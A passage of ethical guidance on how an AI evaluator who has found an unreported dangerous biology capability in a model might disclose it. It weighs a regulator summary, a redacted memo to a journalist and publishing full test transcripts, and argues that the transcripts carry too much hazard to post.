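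A channel that protects a whistleblower's identity isn't necessarily a safe place to send instructions for making a weapon. The people who open the report may be lawyers with no training in biology and no suitable place to store the instructions. The whistleblower should therefore send a summary first, say that she holds more sensitive records, and ask who is qualified to see them. The office that receives the report may not need her copy, since it could ask the company for the originals.

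### Three ways to disclose one result

Suppose the evaluator is choosing between sending a regulator a summary, giving a journalist a redacted memo and putting the full test transcripts online.

In the summary, she would write that the model crossed the company's danger threshold in a biology test on a certain date, and that this result isn't in the published report. She can add that she doesn't know why. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from this, but the regulator would know exactly what to ask for. Although the regulator may be slow, she should start with the summary unless the danger is too close for her to wait.

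Disclosing the memo becomes easier to defend once the regulator has failed. If the memo shows that managers knew of the result and chose to launch anyway, it may be stronger evidence of their conduct than the summary. She should black out any scientific details before the journalist sees it, and choose a different memo if the redacted one wouldn't make sense. Given what happened to Ellsberg, she shouldn't give a journalist anything she couldn't accept being published in full. She should also leave out the name of the pathogen, because an attacker might need it and the public doesn't.

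The transcripts would give biologists the strongest evidence that the model is dangerous, but most readers couldn't tell whether the answers were right. Posting them could do harm even though anyone can buy the model and ask the same questions, because the company can still block those answers, while nobody can remove every copy of a file from the internet. The transcripts may also include her notes on which answers were correct, which would help an attacker avoid mistakes that a novice relying on the model alone might make. She may need to show them to one or two experts, but she has no good reason to post them online, even if the regulator and the newspaper both ignore her.
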